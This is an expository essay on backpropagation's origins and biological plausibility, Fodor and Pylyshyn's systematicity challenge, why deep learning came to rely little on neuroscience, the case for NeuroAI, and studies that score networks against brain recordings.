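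One can check step 5 by changing a weight and rerunning the network. If w₁ alone goes from 0.4 to 0.41, the output becomes 0.41 and the squared error drops by 0.0119, close to 1.2 × 0.01. Checking every weight this way would take a separate run for each one. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one forward and one backward pass, because each step reuses the result of the step after it in the network. In a longer chain, step 4 repeats for every layer.

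The backward calculation did not come from neuroscience. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described it in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. A computer rounds off slightly at every step of a long calculation, and he wanted to know how much each error affects the final result. Paul Werbos used the same kind of calculation in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis on forecasting in the behavioural sciences, and in the early 1980s he described its use for neural networks. Werbos has said the idea came from trying to put Freud's theory of psychic energy into mathematical form, so his version had a source of sorts in psychology.

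*The backstory of backpropagation*, an online history, suggests three reasons why earlier neural network researchers had missed the method. They wanted their units to be discrete, like the parts of digital computers. They expected any method that improves the weights in small steps to get stuck at a poor solution. They also wanted to distance themselves from cybernetics, which included optimal control theory, where engineers used related mathematics.

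Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous with a paper in *Nature* in 1986. They showed that a network's hidden units came to represent useful features of a task without anyone specifying them. They said the procedure as it stood was not a plausible model of how brains learn, but they thought its success made it worth looking for a version that a brain could use.

### Could a brain do this?

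In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) called most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". He objected to backpropagation because, in a brain, information about the error would have to travel quickly backwards along the axon from its synapses, which he thought very unlikely. Still, in an interview on Web of Stories, he called parallel distributed processing "more brain-like" than ordinary computing and expected its ideas to become more useful, though he said nobody could be sure.

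A brain could get round this by using separate fibres to carry the errors back, but their synapses would have to match the forward ones. In step 4 above, the hidden unit's error depends on w₂, the forward synapse's strength of 0.5. The return synapse would need exactly the same strength, and when the forward synapse changed to 0.548, the return synapse would have to change to 0.548 too. Nobody knew how one synapse could copy another's strength. Stephen Grossberg had identified this difficulty, which became known as the weight transport problem.

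In *Competitive Learning* (1987), Grossberg compared backpropagation with several other networks, including his own, adaptive resonance. He had an interest in the outcome, but the weight transport problem doesn't depend on whether his alternative is good.

Timing is also a problem. The forward and backward passes use the same units for different purposes, so a brain would have to keep them apart somehow, perhaps with alternating phases of activity. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) list this among eight objections, along with the question of where the error signal would come from. According to the slides, the cerebellum has fibres that seem to carry a teaching signal, but the cortex has nothing similar.

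Some of these objections have weakened. In 1997 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported that a change in the strength of a neuron's output synapses can spread back to its input synapses. Many had doubted that information about synapses could travel backwards through a cell. In the university's announcement on Newswise (1997), the neurobiologist Mu-ming Poo called the work an important bridge between experimenters and "the neural network community". The work didn't show that this information is an error signal, or that it differs from one input to another in the way that backpropagation requires.

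The best answer to the weight transport problem came in the 2010s, when Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the return weights with fixed random numbers, a method they called feedback alignment. The example above shows why it often works. Suppose the return connection has a fixed strength of −0.3, which has the wrong sign, and the units also pass on negative numbers. The first weight now moves the wrong way, and the output falls from 0.4 to about −0.46 over 15 corrections. By then w₁ has become negative, so the rule for w₂, which is still correct, is pushing w₂ down. Once w₂ is also negative, the return signal has the right sign, and the output rises to 1, with weights of about −0.93 and −0.54. The forward weight now has the same sign as the return weight, so neither has to copy the other.

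This refutes the claim that methods related to backpropagation need exact copies of the forward weights. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment did much worse than backpropagation on large sets of photographs. Later methods, in which the return weights learn to match the forward ones, closed most of that gap.

Other researchers have looked for parts of the cortex that could carry out something like backpropagation. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a review by Whittington and Rafal Bogacz, describes several models in which networks of nerve cells approximate backpropagation and learn about as efficiently. In one family of models, some cells represent what is there and others signal how it differs from what the next area predicted. In another, a single cell does both. The main cells of the cortex have *basal* dendrites near the cell body and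 *apical* dendrites that reach up towards the surface, where much of the feedback from other areas arrives. If the forward signal comes in at the base and the feedback at the top, the mismatch between them could be the cell's error, and learning would not need separate phases.

These models show that a brain could learn in roughly this way, and experiments have begun to test whether it does. In work first reported in 2023, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT let mice control a picture on a screen with the activity of two small groups of neurons. One group turned the picture towards a target that earned a reward, and the other turned it away. The researchers recorded from the cell bodies and the apical dendrites. Signals related to error and reward had opposite signs in the two groups, and they predicted how each neuron's activity would change as the mouse learned. A single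 reward signal broadcast to the whole brain wouldn't differ between the groups in this way. Backpropagation needs this sort of signal, in which each unit gets an error suited to its own effect on the result.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Synapses on basal dendrites changed according to whether the cell fired along with them, roughly as Hebb supposed. Synapses on apical dendrites changed according to the activity of neighbouring synapses, whether or not the cell fired. A single neuron therefore follows at least two learning rules, whereas standard backpropagation uses one rule for every weight. The finding fits models that separate the two kinds of dendrite, but the researchers didn't measure errors.

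Crick's and Grossberg's objections still hold against backpropagation exactly as engineers run it, but they no longer rule out brains doing something similar. We still lack evidence that the cortex passes errors back through several areas in turn, which is the point of the method.

### Do networks explain thought, or only what carries it out?

Crick had asked whether the networks were faithful to neurons. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that even a good model of the brain's wiring might explain nothing about thinking.

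Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called *systematicity*. A traveller can memorise one phrase from a phrase book without knowing the others, but no native speaker knows a language that way. A symbolic system explains systematicity easily, because if it represents the sentence by combining parts for "John", "loves" and "the girl", it can also combine the same parts the other way round. A network could have one unit for each whole sentence, and then it could have the first unit without the second. They held that thought is systematic too, so mental representations must have parts, as sentences do.

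They accepted that the brain is a network of things like threshold units. But the electronics of a VAX, a computer of the time, also form such a network, and a VAX still runs programs that operate on stored symbols. The structure of a system at one level needn't resemble its structure at another, just as a theory of protons doesn't look like a theory of rocks. They concluded that we can learn very little about how people reason from facts about neurons, and that "brain style" modelling had mainly revived an old psychology of associations.

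This is a strong argument against concluding that thinking works like a connectionist model just because the brain is a network. But the VAX example shows only that symbolic and connectionist thinking are both possible, not that thinking is symbolic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that connectionists might present their networks as theories of *implementation*, meaning accounts of how brain tissue carries out symbolic thought. A network would then be more of a brain model than most of the PDP group had claimed, and much less of a theory of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to this, but they noted that most existing networks didn't fit the description, because the modellers had given the units meanings such as phonetic features, and a theory about what mental states represent is already a theory of thought.

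Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument assumes that connectionists avoid structured representations, when many were trying to build them. Smolensky's proposal was one of these, and a small example shows how it works. Let John be the pair of numbers (1, 2) and the girl be (3, 1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved be (1, −1). Multiply every number in a person's pair by every number in that person's role, then add the results for the two people:

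| | First role number | Second role number |
|---|---|---|
| First person number | 1×1 + 3×1 = 4 | 1×1 + 3×(−1) = −2 |
| Second person number | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 2×1 + 1×(−1) = 1 |

The thought "John loves the girl" is now spread over four units with activities 4, −2, 3 and 1, and no unit stands for John. Half the sum of each row, (4, −2) and (3, 1), gives (1, 2), which represents John, the lover. Half the difference within each row gives (3, 1), which represents the girl, the one he loves. The same units and procedure also work for "the girl loves John".

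A critic can answer that this network only implements symbols. *Connectionism and the language of thought* describes the resulting dilemma, in which a network is either mere association or mere implementation, and argues that the dilemma depends on a misunderstanding. The answer depends largely on whether the symbolic description is exact. A programmer can ignore a computer's electronics because the program's rules predict exactly what the computer will do. Smolensky thought that symbolic rules describe conscious, step-by-step reasoning quite precisely but describe intuition only roughly. If he was right, then one can't predict intuitive thinking without the network, and the network is part of the psychology. Testing his view requires evidence about how people behave, as well as logic.

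The challenge is still in dispute. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met it. They trained a network on many small invented languages, in which some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The network then had to apply the operations of a new language to a word it had seen only on its own. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the same network further and found failures that are hard to square with systematic behaviour:

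- They tried 100 random phrases in the type of language that Lake and Baroni had used for testing. The network got 51 right however they matched words with colours, and it got 25 wrong every time.
- On one phrase, it was right 62% of the time when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. Shuffling the order of the examples, as Lake suggested, raised these figures to 73% and 41%.
- It could learn to repeat a disc between two and eight times, as in its training, but not nine times, or once.
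- When they trained a version with no four-fold repetition, it couldn't reliably learn that either, though it had practised three and five.

These results count against Lake and Baroni's claim, though nobody has tested people on the same new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and they are surely right about repeating something nine times. Their broader conclusion, that current networks with a general-purpose design don't behave systematically, goes beyond their evidence. They tested one type of small network with a tiny vocabulary, and their only figure for a large language model is 58% for GPT-4, a 2023 model that later ones have far surpassed.

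Goodale and Mascarenhas also make an argument that better scores would not answer. A language might have only four sentences, which a symbolic theory would write as aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list and behave perfectly. But if every mind that knows one of them knows all four, a theory has to explain why, which a list doesn't do. They think symbolic theories explain this "by default" and networks don't.

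They admit in a footnote that symbols produce systematicity only by default. One can write a symbolic system that allows a to come first in a sentence but not b, and it would understand aRb but not bRa. So symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. They make it the simplest option, and a defender of symbols still has to explain why evolution or learning would have produced the simplest option in people.

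## Why did deep learning come to depend so little on neuroscience?

In 2016 Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville published *Deep Learning*, which became the standard textbook on the subject. They wrote that neuroscience was still an important source of inspiration but "no longer the predominant guide for the field". Their main explanation was that nobody knew enough about the brain to use it as a guide. To learn which algorithms the brain uses, researchers would need to monitor thousands of connected neurons at once, which they couldn't yet do.

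Engineers also dropped ideas they had already taken from neuroscience. The papers that introduced each technique help explain why. They usually give the inventors' reason for trying it, though others often kept it for a different reason.

### Convolution

Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals bars and edges. Some cells, which they called simple, responded only to a bar at a particular angle in a particular position. Others, which they called complex, also responded best to one angle but kept responding when the bar's position changed slightly. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects signals from many simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different positions.

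Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this arrangement into a network called the neocognitron, published in 1980. It alternates two kinds of layer. In one, the units in each sheet detect the same feature in different places. In the other, each unit responds if any of a small group of neighbouring detectors does. The network learned without being given the correct answers. Fukushima wanted to understand how brains recognise patterns, and he thought a network that recognised them as well as people do would be a powerful clue. By Rosenblatt's definition, the neocognitron was a brain model.

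Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used a similar design for a different purpose in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). They argued that a network generalises better if its design builds in knowledge of the task. A feature such as the end of a pen stroke can turn up anywhere in an image, so detectors in different places can share one set of weights. In effect, the network slides a small filter across the image, which is an operation known as convolution. For example, a filter with weights −1 and 1 subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, so it detects the left edge of a bright area:

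| Row of pixels | Filter's outputs | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |

When an edge moves, the response to it moves too, but a later unit that keeps only the largest response gives the same output, much as a complex cell does.

Sharing weights also leaves fewer numbers to adjust. The first layer of LeCun's network had 768 units, each connected to 25 pixels. Counting the biases, that makes 19,968 connections, but they used only 1,068 adjustable numbers. If each unit had had its own weight for each of the 256 pixels, the layer would have needed about 197,000. The group had only 7,291 digits to train on, and a network with fewer adjustable numbers can't memorise its examples so easily. The trained network misread 5% of 2,007 new digits.

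In a longer 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues traced the alternating layers to Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, through Fukushima's work. Convolution is therefore a brain-inspired method, probably the clearest one. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville wrote that convolutional networks are perhaps "the greatest success story of biologically inspired artificial intelligence".

But engineers kept only the parts of Fukushima's design that helped. They replaced its unsupervised learning with backpropagation. They also made the shared weights exactly equal, although each cell in a brain has its own synapses and nobody knows of a mechanism that would keep thousands of them identical. Engineers might have thought of sharing weights even without the research on cats' vision. In the late 1980s, Alex Waibel and colleagues shared weights across time in a network that recognised speech sounds,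 because a "b" can occur at any moment in a recording.

### Rectified units

The rectifier, which turns negative totals into zero, has several origins. Fukushima used it in a visual network in 1969. Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton reintroduced it in 2010 with a statistical argument. They imagined replacing one on-or-off unit with infinitely many copies that had the same weights but higher and higher thresholds, and showed that a rectifier with some noise approximates the copies' total output with little computation. A year later, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio argued from biology that the rectifier describes real neurons better than the smooth curves then in use. They also said that it leaves many units at exactly zero, which resembles the brain, where they estimated that 1 to 4% of neurons are active at once.

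Most engineers adopted the rectifier for speed. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton reported in 2012 that a small network with rectifiers reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with a smooth curve. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the unit's function at every layer. For the logistic curve, which was common in earlier networks, the slope is never more than 0.25. After ten layers, this factor alone shrinks the signal to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size. A rectifier that is switched on has a slope of 1, so its slope doesn't shrink the signal.

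Biology gave people one reason to try the rectifier, but they kept it because of its arithmetic. Designers have since replaced it in many language models with smoother variants that score slightly better. Noam Shazeer, a Google engineer, tested several of these in 2020 and published the results though he could not explain the variants' success, joking that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Others adopted the variants because the scores were better.

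### Dropout

Hinton and four colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to stop large networks from memorising their training examples. For each example, dropout switches off each hidden unit with a probability of one half. After training, all the units stay on, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best ordinary network had made 160 mistakes. Dropout cut this to about 130, and to about 110 when it also removed a fifth of the pixels at random.

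Hinton's group explained that a unit can't rely on particular partners if they may vanish, so it has to learn something useful on its own. A network with n hidden units also has 2ⁿ possible versions, and using all the units at half strength roughly averages those versions' predictions. The group also noticed a similarity between dropout and a theory of why sex evolved. According to the theory, sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes that work well together, but it favours genes that work well with many different partners. In a fuller 2014 paper, Nitish Srivastava and the others presented this similarity as a motivation for dropout.

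The 2014 dropout paper drew its analogy from evolutionary biology. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017), a review co-written by a co-founder of DeepMind, nevertheless presents dropout as a case of neuroscience informing AI, motivated by the random firing of neurons. Hinton has made that comparison in lectures, so it has some basis, but the 2014 paper doesn't give it as the motivation. Dropout is better classed as an engineering technique with a biological analogy attached.

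### Attention and the transformer

Attention was developed to solve an engineering problem in machine translation. In 2014 the best neural systems read a sentence one word at a time, compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and produced the translation from that list. They did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio suspected that the fixed length was the cause, so they let the network look back at every word of the original each time it produced a new one, and learn how much weight to give each. They described this as a search. Bahdanau later recalled that the idea came from translation exercises at school, in which his eyes went back and forth between the two texts, and that Bengio suggested the word "attention", a term from psychology, late in the writing of the paper.

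In the version that most systems now use, the network turns each word into three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update its description of "it" in "the dog crossed the street because it was tired", the network multiplies the query for "it" by each other word's key, number by number, and adds the products to get a score for that word. If "dog" scores 2 and "street" scores 0 after scaling, and we ignore the other words, the network raises e to each score, which gives 7.39 and 1, and divides each result by their sum to get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The new description of "it" is 0.88 times the value of "dog" plus 0.12 times the value of "street".

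In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a network built from little besides attention and ordinary layers. They wanted to speed up training. A recurrent network, in which units feed back into the network at the next step, can't process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, but a transformer processes all the words of a training sentence at once. They also chose their method of scoring how relevant one word is to another over a rival method because it could use "highly optimized matrix multiplication code". Their best model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. They gave no reasons from neuroscience. If anything, the transformer is less like the brain than a recurrent network is, because the brain is full of feedback loops.

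Researchers could also improve networks by making them larger. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University reported that, given enough data, a language model's prediction error falls steadily in proportion to the model's size raised to the power −0.076, so a model ten times larger has about 16% less error. The exact shape of the network made little difference by comparison. OpenAI's largest model grew from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in 2019 to 175 billion in 2020.

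As training datasets grew, even convolution became optional. Also in 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. When trained on about a million images, the transformer did a few percentage points worse than a comparable convolutional network. When trained on up to 300 million, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning that with enough data a network can learn what designers used to build in, including the structure that Fukushima took from the visual cortex.

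Some researchers still give the brain more credit for these methods. The engineers at the workshop behind *NeuroAI and Beyond* described attention as "in essence akin" to how an object's surroundings affect cortical cells' response to it. In a survey, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) say that attention and training large models on broad data mirror processes in the cortex and in memory. These similarities may be real, but they don't show that anyone borrowed from the brain, because designs that solve similar problems can resemble each other.

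### What decided which ideas survived

The field judged ideas by test error, the share of mistakes on examples the network hasn't seen. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, with an error of 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network included a step that imitates lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, and it lowered their error by 1.2 percentage points. Two years later Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman tried the same step in a deeper network. It used more memory and time and didn't reduce the error, so they left it out, even though real neurons do inhibit their neighbours.

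Computing hardware favoured networks that work differently from the brain. Running a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each on a batch of 100 examples takes 100 million multiplications, which can be done in parallel. Graphics chips, developed for video games, are very good at this kind of work. The 2012 network had 60 million adjustable numbers and trained in under a week on two of them. In a brain, most cells are silent at any moment and the rest fire at irregular times. A program that imitates this has to keep fetching small pieces of data from unpredictable places in memory, which is slow.

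In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker named this problem the "hardware lottery", in which an idea can win because it suits the available machines and not because it is better. Jason Eshraghian, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, uses the phrase in *NeuroAI and Beyond* to argue that good ideas from neuroscience get lost because they don't map onto graphics chips. The workshop's hardware group wants more brain-like machines, but it agreed with the engineers that updating a network layer by layer may remain the best compromise between cost and speed as long as cheap memory works as it does now.

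Statisticians explained neural networks without referring to neurons. In 1994 Warren Sarle of the SAS Institute, a statistics software company, argued that the most common networks were "nothing more than nonlinear regression and discriminant models". He translated their terms into statistical ones, with weights as parameter estimates, the bias as an intercept, and training as estimation. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman likewise called networks "just nonlinear statistical models" in their widely used textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*.

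They had a good argument. Suppose each target d equals the network's output y plus some random noise with a bell-shaped distribution of width σ. The probability of observing d is then proportional to

exp(−(d − y)² / 2σ²)

For independent examples, these probabilities are multiplied together. The logarithm of the product is a constant minus the sum of the (d − y)² terms divided by 2σ², so the weights that make the data most probable are the ones that give the smallest squared error. Training a network to minimize squared error is therefore a case of maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method since the 1920s. A similar argument applies to language models, which learn to give a high probability to the word that actually comes next.

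This gave researchers a theory of what training does, which helped them decide how large a network should be and how to measure its errors. Imitating the brain was a distraction from this work. Christopher Bishop wrote in his 2006 textbook on pattern recognition that biological realism would impose "entirely unnecessary constraints" on practical applications.

Neuroscience also had no rule for training networks with many layers. Hubel and Wiesel's work suggested how to arrange the units, but a network's performance depends mostly on its weights. Hebb's rule uses only the activity at a connection's two ends, so it can't determine whether changing a weight in the second layer would improve the output of the tenth. Backpropagation can. It is biologically implausible, but that mattered only to people who wanted a model of the brain. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville wrote in 2016 that neuroscience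 had inspired several architectures, but that too little was known about how brains learn to guide the training of networks. They also noted that more realistic units hadn't yet improved performance.

The lack of a learning rule from neuroscience probably mattered most. LeCun's network already differed from Fukushima's in its learning rule in 1989, when neither the hardware nor the amount of data favoured neural networks over other methods. Later, test scores and graphics chips made backpropagation hard to replace, because any rule from biology had to compete with thirty years of work on making it fast.

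### Counting the citations

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the drift in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, which uses the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers, to track AI's references to other fields from 1950 onwards. Early AI papers cited philosophy, geography and art unusually often, while recent ones cite mathematics and computer science most strongly. In their summary of the project, they describe a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". According to the blog New Savanna (2024), their chart shows citations of psychology peaking in the mid-1960s and falling steadily until 1990, while citations of mathematics rose throughout.

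If that reading is right, most of the turn away from psychology happened while symbolic AI dominated the field, decades before deep learning, so deep learning can't be its main cause.

Wahle, Ruas and Abdalla (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, analysed about 77,000 papers on language processing, the field that produced the transformer, and scored how evenly their 3.1 million references were spread over 23 fields. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each field's share, so it is 0 if all references go to one field and close to 1 if they are spread evenly. It fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest on record. If one field dominates and the remaining references are spread thinly over the others, the leading field's share rose from about 64% to about 83%. Computer science dominates, while linguistics gets less than 8% of references and psychology less than 3%.

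These studies are about psychology rather than neuroscience. Also, a small share of a fast-growing field can still be a large number of papers. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 1,006 papers on large language models from 2023 to 2025 cited 2,544 different works of psychology. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, compared neuroscience and AI directly for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly borrows tools from AI, while much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts.

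The separation also shows up within neuroscience. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) reports that 23 of the 421 journals it covers published nearly a third of the AI-related papers from 1970 to 2019. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) measures how widely the papers that cite a given paper are spread across the field's topics. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the spread for AI-related papers peaked above that for other papers twice, in 1976 and 1989. The second peak came soon after *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which suggests that the revival of the 1980s did reach ordinary neuroscientists for a while.

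Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, though. They can understate it, because people stop citing the source of an idea once it is common knowledge. An engineer who uses convolution today will cite a recent network or nothing, not a 1962 paper on cat vision. Citations can also overstate influence, because a paper may cite neuroscience in an opening sentence about the brain even if neuroscience played no part in the work.

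### The case for NeuroAI

Researchers in NeuroAI, which combines neuroscience and AI so that each informs the other, think engineers underrate how much AI has drawn from neuroscience. In his statement for *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory describes the history of AI as one of "borrowing ideas from neuroscience, squinting, and translating them into algorithms". His examples are neural networks, convolution and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

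Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, examined such claims and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain but that ideas moved mostly from AI to neuroscience. Reinforcement learning both drew on psychology and influenced neuroscience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed its main algorithm, temporal-difference learning, partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn. In the 1990s neuroscientists used that algorithm to explain why cells that release dopamine respond to unexpected rewards.

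Another example is experience replay, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again in random order. DeepMind used it in 2015 to train a network to play Atari games and called it biologically inspired, since the hippocampus replays recent events during rest. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced it in the early 1990s to help programs learn more from each experience.

Neuroscience's role in motivating researchers supports Zador's view better than a list of techniques does. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines often beat neural networks, and anyone guided only by test error would have switched. Hinton was among the few who kept working on neural networks, partly because the brain is a network that learns. Hassabis similarly calls the brain the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible. So neuroscience may have contributed few details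 to deep learning and still have kept research on it going until computers were powerful enough.

Blake Richards, of McGill University and Google, argues that neuroscience and AI share problems whether or not they share solutions. Birds and aeroplanes both have to deal with lift and friction, and brains and AI systems both have to work out which of their many connections to change. In 1955 Oettinger had used the same comparison with birds and aeroplanes to argue that engineers needn't follow nature. Both are right, since an engineer can learn from birds that an aeroplane needs lift without having to copy their flapping wings.

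For the future, advocates mostly point to three things that brains do better.

**Energy.** Zador notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while the chips that run AI systems need thousands. At 20 watts, a person's brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours by the age of 20. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly 370 times as much. The comparison somewhat favors the brain, because one trained model can serve millions of people while every person has to learn separately, and because the brain's figure leaves out the energy used in evolution. The workshop's remedies include putting memory and computation in the same place and computing only where something changes. Eshraghian says that such ideas are already used in products.

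Children learn to talk from far less language than a model needs. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that Alex Warstadt and colleagues organised in 2023, limited entrants to 100 million words, their upper estimate of what a child needs. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on easy material before harder material, but this mostly failed. The winners improved the architecture and outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. That supports the advocates' claim that models can learn from much less, but the gain came from engineering. The workshop was still asking in 2025 whether language models should go through something like early childhood.

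Animals move through the world with a skill that robots lack. One lesson from them is that moving through the world may not require measuring it. If the image of an approaching wall widens from 10 to 11 units in a tenth of a second, and the speed is constant, the wall is exactly one second away, whatever its distance or speed. Cornelia Fermüller and Yiannis Aloimonos of the University of Maryland have built robots that use visual motion in a similar spirit to jump gaps or pass through openings without knowing their size in metres. This is the most concrete of the recent gains, though Fermüller says that brain-like sensors and processors have so far handled only relatively low-level tasks.

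Advocates also want models that keep learning after release. Most language models' weights stay fixed after training, and updating them tends to damage what the models learned before. The NeuroAI Workshop's *2nd International Workshop on Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro* (2026), which meets in February 2027, asks how brains adjust their learning to the context without forgetting so much. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, one of the editors of *NeuroAI and Beyond*, suggests adding rapid, temporary weight changes that would hold a line of thought for hours.

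Sejnowski's statement also describes the reasoning of language models as rudimentary, which was doubtful when the workshop met in August 2025 and is plainly wrong now. Engineers have seen many predictions of this kind fail. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in "how we think we think". He held this view even though his own work owed a good deal to the study of animal learning.

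The workshop's participants listed "not enough 'success stories'", or at least not enough visible ones, among the field's weaknesses, and complained that most AI researchers don't care about neuroscience. They partly blamed money, because academics can't afford to test their ideas at the scale where AI systems compete. That may well be right, but it also means that nobody has yet shown a method taken from recent neuroscience beating a standard transformer of the same cost at the tasks transformers are built for, so engineers with deadlines have little reason to wait for one.

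## Do today's networks resemble the brain anyway?

Engineers stopped following neuroscience, but the systems they built might still resemble the brain. A network can also serve as a brain model even if its builders never thought of it as one. Rosenblatt's definition requires only an attempt at explanation, and a neuroscientist can make that attempt with a network that someone else built to label photographs.

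*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) uses a neural network as a model of visual cortex to explain conflicting results about the perirhinal cortex, an area in the temporal lobe. People with damage to this area often have trouble telling similar objects apart, but monkeys without it had passed the perceptual tests they were given. The researchers ran the monkeys' test images through a network trained to classify photographs, whose layers they had already matched to recordings from macaque visual cortex. A simple readout from the network predicted the choices of monkeys with and without the damage. Visual cortex alone was therefore probably enough for those tests, so the monkeys' success is not evidence that the perirhinal cortex plays no part in perception.

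### How researchers score a network against a brain

Researchers record brain activity while people or animals look at images, read or listen. They give a network the same material and record the values of its units. For each recording site, they use part of the material to find the weighted sum of those values that best matches the brain's responses, without changing the network's own weights. They then use that sum to predict the responses to the rest of the material, and score the predictions.

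Researchers use a weighted sum because it is limited. A more flexible map could itself produce much of the match with the brain, which would then be wrongly attributed to the network.

The recordings are also noisy, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it receives the same input. Suppose a neuron's responses to a set of images have a variance of 10, of which 6 comes from differences between the images and 4 from random fluctuation. Even a perfect model could predict only 60% of the variance. This limit is the *noise ceiling*, and researchers estimate it by repeating the same inputs and checking how well the responses agree. A network that predicts 30% of the total variance has reached half the ceiling, so it scores 50%.

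### Networks and visual cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded neural activity in two macaques while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images of objects such as chairs, faces and boats, at many sizes and angles and against unrelated backgrounds. They recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the highest area on the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, and 128 sites in V4, which supplies most of IT's input.

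The researchers tried thousands of small convolutional networks on the same images. Networks that were better at naming an image's category were also better at predicting responses in IT. The correlation was 0.55 among networks chosen at random and 0.78 among those found by a search for accuracy, even though the search used no brain data. They then built a larger network that matched human accuracy. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below predicted 51.7% in V4. An imaginary model that knew every image's category perfectly predicted IT much less well, so the network's success didn't come from categories alone.

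This was an impressive result, since the network had not been trained on data from monkeys' neurons. But convolution came from research on visual cortex, so the builders had designed some of the likeness into the network. About half of the predictable activity also remained unexplained.

Later work made it harder to say which network was the best model. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, a 2021 comparison, Katherine Storrs and colleagues tested nine network designs against brain scans of people looking at 62 images of objects. Training improved the networks' predictions of brain activity, but after training and fitting to the scans, all nine did about equally well. The designs may share whatever makes them match the brain, such as a series of layers that each take input from small regions of the one before, or the test may not be sensitive enough to tell them apart.

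### Language models and the language areas

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 43 language models. It used three sets of recordings: brain scans of people reading short passages, signals from electrodes on the brains of five people reading sentences, and scans of five people listening to stories. GPT-2 XL, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the first two and reached 32% on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), while skill at other language tasks was unrelated to brain scores. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Even untrained versions of GPT-2 XL, with random weights, scored about 51%, which suggested that the transformer design was brain-like even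 before training.

The 100% is relative to a ceiling, which for the passages was a correlation of 0.32. The square of 0.32 is about 0.10, so a score of 100% meant predicting roughly a tenth of the raw variance.

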